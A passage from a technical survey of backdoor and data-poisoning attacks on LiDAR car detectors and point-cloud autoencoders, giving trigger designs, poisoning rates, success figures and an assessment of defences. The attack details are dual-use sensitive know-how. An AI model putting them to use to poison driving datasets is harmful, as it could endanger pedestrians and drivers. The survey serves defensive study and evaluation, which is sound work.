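| Corruption test (PointCRT) | the severity at which the label changes | a single label to follow |
| Deleting influential points (PointCVaR) | the score of the predicted class | a single score, since every box has its own |
| Trigger search | a prediction to push towards a target class | a single prediction, and for hiding attacks a target class |
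| Training-data filters | one feature list and one label per sample | a rule for dividing the scene into samples |

Some of these gaps look fairly easy to close. A voting defence could treat boxes that overlap heavily as the same object, and a data filter could use the annotated boxes to cut each training scene into separate objects. Attacks that hide an object are harder to handle. If the detector doesn't report a car, there is no box to vote on or to track across the corruptions. If the attacker has deleted the car's box from the training data, a filter that examines annotated objects skips that car.

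### Hiding a car with an object on its roof

*Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) presented the first backdoor attack on a LiDAR detector. The attacker supplies training scans in which some cars have an object on the roof, such as a ball with a radius of 0.4 m, and deletes those cars' bounding boxes. The detector learns not to report cars with such an object. The attacker chooses where on the roof to put the object by training a separate detector and looking for the position that most changes the features it computes for the car.

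The team poisoned 14% of the training scans for PIXOR, a detector that represents each scan as a grid seen from above. In KITTI scans, the detector missed 92% of the cars carrying the trigger, compared with 74% when the trigger's position on the roof was random. The team then drove a LiDAR-equipped car towards a parked sedan. The detector missed the sedan in 97% of scans with an exercise ball on its roof and in 96% with a cargo bag.

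Zhang and colleagues tested one defence, data augmentation. They added scans of cars with harmless roof objects, equal in number to the poisoned scans, and kept the cars' bounding boxes so that a roof object would no longer reliably indicate "no car". The attack success rate with the cargo bag fell from 94% to 77% when the added objects were a mix of spheres, cylinders and cuboids, and to 72% when they were all cuboids, the same basic shape as the bag.

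Rotation augmentation works the same way and nearly eliminates the 10° rotation trigger in classifiers. The approach may be less effective here because the poisoned scans repeat one object at one carefully chosen position, while the harmless objects vary in size and place. The obvious next step would be to try a larger number of harmless scans, which the team didn't report doing.

Someone checking the annotations could notice a car without a box, so the team built a second version that leaves the boxes of all real cars in place. It adds clusters of points that carry the trigger. The network represents these clusters much like cars, but people don't recognise them as cars. When 50 people looked for vehicles in the poisoned scans, they correctly picked out the fake ones in only 13.5% of their observations. This version hid 75% of triggered cars in KITTI scans, and the sedan in 89% to 94% of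 the road scans.

### Reflective materials and cameras

Li, Wen and colleagues followed in 2023 with BadLiDet, which makes small handcrafted changes to the raw scan and isn't limited to one trigger shape. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues argue in *MOBA* (2025, presented at AAAI in 2026) that such triggers work poorly on the road because their designers ignored how real materials reflect a laser.

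MOBA's trigger is an 8-by-12-inch metal plate, coated with titanium dioxide paint and disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign on the rear window. The paint scatters light in many directions, so the scanner gets a strong return from most angles. MOBA simulated the plate's intensity values, inserted the simulated plate into 15% of the KITTI training scans, and tested the detectors on about 500 real scans.

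The main attack shrinks the car's bounding box. Its success rate averaged 93.5% over four detectors. The paper defines success here as the proportion by which the boxes shrink, so this isn't necessarily the share of cars affected. On the three detectors that use only LiDAR, BadLiDet reached 40% to 50% and the 2022 roof attack 34% to 43%. Both had to use MOBA's flat plate as their trigger, which puts the roof attack at a disadvantage because it originally relied on bulky objects.

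Chaturvedi and colleagues tested no defence, but two common forms of augmentation in their training, geometric transformations and random sampling of points, didn't stop the attack. Ignoring the intensity values might not stop it either. When the simulated plate in the training data had no intensity values, the attack with the real plate still succeeded 81.6% of the time, so the detector seems to have relied largely on the positions of the plate's points.

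The 2022 team suggested adding a camera but didn't test it. MOBA's results show that this may not help if a single network learns from both sensors. In tests on MVX-Net, which combines LiDAR with camera images, Chaturvedi's team put the trigger only in the LiDAR data. The shrinking attack still reached 95.9%, but the attack that hides the car reached only 58.3%, compared with 95.3% on the LiDAR-only detector VoxelNet.

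*BadFusion* (2024) attacks such combined systems with a trigger in the camera image instead. In both attacks, the false annotations teach the network to give the wrong answer even though one sensor's data is clean. An operator could compare the outputs of two separate detectors, one for each sensor, trained on independently annotated data. None of these papers tested this.

### Mirage and correct labels

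All of these attacks need false annotations, which a careful company might find. *Mirage*, which Ziba Parsons and Ang Li released in June 2026, needs none. The attacker puts an object on or near cars that a data-collection vehicle will pass, and the annotators label those cars correctly. Later, when a pedestrian or cyclist carries the same object, a detector trained on this data reports that person as a car.

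Parsons and Li computed the trigger using their own detector. They started with 250 random points in a ball of 1 m radius, then moved the points until the detector detected a car at the ball's position. They copied each point four times with tiny shifts and inserted the resulting 1,000 points into 16 of 3,260 KITTI training scans, or 0.5%. They then fine-tuned PointPillars, a detector that divides the scan into vertical columns, on this data.

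PointPillars classified 63% of triggered pedestrians and 83% of triggered cyclists as cars, an average of 73%. It missed another 26%. When the trigger was a ball of random points in both training and testing, it classified 42% as cars and missed 58%.

Even the random ball therefore stopped the detector from recognising any of these people. It isn't clear how much of this is due to the backdoor, because *Mirage* reports no test of either ball on a detector trained on clean data. A dense ball around a pedestrian could disrupt detection by itself, and Parsons and Li had optimised theirs to look like a car to an unpoisoned detector. If most of the 73% would occur without the backdoor, removing the poisoned scans from the training data would help little, and the defence would have to work on incoming scans.

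The 73% also depends on a lenient definition of success, which counts any reported car that has a confidence of at least 0.1 and lies within 3 m of the trigger. The attack was weaker on SECOND, a detector that divides the scan into small 3D cells, even with 10% poisoning and a 5 m limit. It turned 47.5% of people into cars, fewer than the random ball's 56.5%. With a minimum confidence of 0.5, the rates were 25.5% for the attack and 8.0% for the random ball.

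Poisoning lowered PointPillars' mean average precision (a combined measure of missed objects and wrong boxes) on clean scans by 6.1 points to 57.5. Parsons and Li attribute the drop to fine-tuning, because poisoning with the random ball lowered the score by 7.7 points. But both runs used poisoned data, so neither shows how far the score would have fallen after fine-tuning on clean data.

All of these tests were digital. Parsons and Li describe how an attacker could build the trigger from small reflectors on a thin dark frame, but they haven't built one. In the experiments, the trigger had 1,000 points at any distance, whereas a real object returns fewer points the further away it is.

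### The argument that existing defences would fail

*Mirage* does not test any defences either, but argues from the attack's design that existing ones would struggle, starting with outlier filters on incoming scans. Pedestrians and cyclists have few points, especially at a distance, so a strict filter would delete them from the scan.

This is convincing for a filter that uses the same cut-off at every distance. If the laser beams are 0.2° apart, neighbouring points on a surface facing the scanner are about 3.5 cm apart at 10 m and 17 cm apart at 50 m, so a filter that deletes widely spaced points would remove a distant pedestrian before it removed any of the dense ball. A better filter could adjust for distance and flag clusters with more points than an object of that size can return at that range. This would make the digital trigger easy to find far from the car, but a physical trigger would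 be subject to the same limits as other objects and might not be flagged.

Parsons and Li also consider searching the training data for the trigger's reflections. They expect a physical trigger to return the highest intensity the sensor can record. But road signs throughout KITTI do the same, so a simple intensity threshold would flag them too. Parsons and Li give no false-alarm rate. Searching only for bright clusters that touch an annotated car would exclude most signs, although reflective number plates could still cause false alarms. The trigger in the experiments had random intensities between half and full scale, so nobody has tested the physical trigger that this search is meant to find.

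Filters that look for unusual features would plausibly also struggle, particularly with only 16 poisoned scans, because the poisoned cars have correct labels and the trigger's features are mixed with those of the car and the rest of the scene. A filter that examines each annotated car separately would reduce the mixing.

Another option is to rotate incoming scans. In a 2024 survey by Zhang, Hou and Yuan, cited in *Mirage*, rotation was on average the best simple geometric defence against adversarial attacks on detectors, but it gave little protection once the attacker knew about it. It may do even less against a ball used as a trigger, because a ball looks much the same from every side.

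### Recovering the hidden car

The best experimental evidence for a scene-level defence concerns the roof attack. *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that several of the attack's designers later worked on. The defence looks for the car instead of the trigger, because the laser still hits a car that the detector fails to report.

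The software removes the road surface from the scan, groups the remaining points ahead into clusters and picks the cluster that looks most like a vehicle. If the detector has reported no vehicle there, a small network estimates the surface of the hidden car from the cluster. The software then deletes points that are too far from this surface, puts the rest back into the scan and runs the detector on the result.

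The team compared this with three older methods. One smooths the scan, and another looks for the empty "shadow" that an object casts behind it. The third, RLDef, uses reinforcement learning to search for the points to delete (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *An Online Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*). The table gives the results for the roof backdoor in KITTI scans. Without a defence, the detector found 11% of the cars.

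| Defence | Hidden cars found | Time per scan |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 4% | 0.29 s |
| Shadow detection | 83% | 18.2 s |
| RLDef | 75–82% | 2.7–3.2 s |
| Surface estimation | 88–93% | about 0.06 s |

On real roads, surface estimation found a parked sedan in 87% to 90% of the attacked scans and a moving one in 88% to 91%. The method doesn't depend on knowing the trigger. When trained only on two attacks that use specially shaped objects, the network still found 86.7% of the cars hidden by the backdoor.

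In simulated streets, the defence caused the detector to report a bus shelter as a vehicle in 2.1% of scans, a billboard in 1.3% and a barricade in 1.1%. At ten scans per second, the shelter would produce about one false vehicle every five seconds while it is in view.

The defence starts only when the detector reports no vehicle at the cluster. In a Mirage attack, the detector reports a pedestrian as a vehicle, so the defence would probably never start. MOBA's shrunken box might also count as a report. Even when MOBA hides the car completely, the attack's plate lies flat against the rear window, so its points would be close to the estimated surface and the software would probably keep them. Zhang and colleagues did not test any of these cases or BadLiDet.

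After the network was retrained to estimate the surfaces of pedestrians, the defence succeeded in 88.9% of cases against PCBA, the cluster attack on classifiers. But a classifier receives objects already cut out of the scene. In a full scan, the defence would still need some indication that an object reported as a car is really a pedestrian.

### What a convincing test would measure

A convincing test would run a backdoored detector and a clean one on the same drives, with and without the trigger and the defence. The clean detector would show whether the trigger itself disrupts detection without a backdoor. *Mirage* lacks this comparison. The defence succeeds if triggered objects regain a box with the right class, position and size, and all other objects keep their boxes.

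Evaluations need to report accuracy separately by class and distance. A filter could delete most pedestrians beyond 40 m and barely change the average, because nearby objects dominate it.

The timing of failures also matters. A car travelling at 40 km/h covers about 11 m per second, and a typical scanner makes ten scans in that time. If the defence misses a hidden car in one scan out of ten and the misses are scattered, tracking software can probably fill the gaps. If all the misses occur in the last few metres, the same 90% detection rate could end in a collision. Tests on randomly selected scans can't distinguish these cases. Tests on whole drives could, and they would also measure false alarms per hour.

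A test of a defence should use a real object and a real scanner, and include an attacker who knows the defence and adapts the trigger to it. Zhang and colleagues come closest, with road tests and a measured false-alarm rate, but only for attacks that hide vehicles.

### When the output is a shape

Reconstruction networks output shapes rather than labels or boxes. An autoencoder rebuilds each shape from a short list of numbers, called a latent code. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues described backdoored autoencoders that output the attacker's shape instead of the original object when the trigger is present.

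Yang's team measures the attack by the Chamfer distance between the output and the attacker's shape, because reconstruction outputs no class label and so has no natural success rate. On ModelNet40, with 10% of the training data poisoned and a monitor as the target, the ball trigger gave an average distance of 0.0011. The distance between ordinary objects and their reconstructions was 0.0049, so the network reproduced the attacker's monitor more accurately than ordinary objects.

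IRBA, the local deformation, did worse, at 0.0059. A deformed chair still contains most of the information about the original, which pulls the output back towards a chair. To counter this, the team added a training term that makes the latent codes of triggered objects follow a bell-shaped distribution unrelated to their original class. On ShapeNetPart, this reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0138 for IRBA and from 0.0047 to 0.0023 for iBA, the reconstruction trigger.

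Yang and colleagues did not test any defence, but they suggest that patterns in the latent codes could help people audit suspicious models. Their plots indicate that this would depend on the trigger. Objects with the ball formed a separate group, while IRBA objects lay among or near the ordinary ones. But in Gao's plots of a backdoored classifier, IRBA objects formed their own cluster. A classifier has to separate triggered objects from their original class to label them differently, and an autoencoder may not separate them as clearly. An audit method that works on classifiers could therefore miss the same trigger in a reconstruction network.

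Autoencoders allow a check that classifiers don't, because the output should match the input. If a chair goes in and a monitor comes out, the distance between the two should be far larger than the usual reconstruction error, so the software could reject the result without knowing the trigger. Yang's team didn't test this. The check wouldn't work for a network that is supposed to change the shape, for example by completing a partial scan. It also wouldn't work when another model uses the latent code directly, because then there is no rebuilt shape to compare.
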